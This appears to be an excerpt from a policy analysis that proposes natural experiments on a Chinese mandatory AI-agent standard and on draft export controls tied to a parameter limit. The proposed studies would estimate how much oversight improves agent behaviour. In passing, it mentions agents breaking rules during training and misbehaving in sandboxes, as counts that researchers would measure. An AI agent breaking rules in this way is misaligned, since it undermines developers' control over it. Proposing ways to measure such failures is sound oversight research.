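China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents offers the best chance to test the effect of oversight, because it will take effect on a known date and bind Chinese developers but not most foreign ones. Researchers could choose Chinese and foreign agents of similar capability now and test them every few months, starting well before that date because companies may adapt early. If the Chinese agents' scores improved by 12 points and the foreign agents' by 5, the 7-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the standard's effect. The estimate would be too low if foreign developers copied the Chinese rules, as the race model suggests they might.

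Such a study should run every scenario in both Chinese and English, with human and AI judges from both countries. It would also need information that only companies have, such as how many people and how much computing power they assign to alignment, and how often their agents break rules during training. A count of incidents means little without the number of tasks. Developers can supply that number, as DeepSeek did when it gave a figure of about 3 million sandboxes a day for one unit of its system, but they would also have to report how many of those sandboxes had an agent that misbehaved.

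The draft export controls could provide a second test if the final version keeps the limit of 2 trillion parameters. Models just above and just below the limit should be mostly alike, except that the larger ones need a licence. Researchers could compare how long developers test each kind before release and how well the models behave. The comparison would fail if developers deliberately kept their models below the limit, because more careful developers might then be more common on one side of it.
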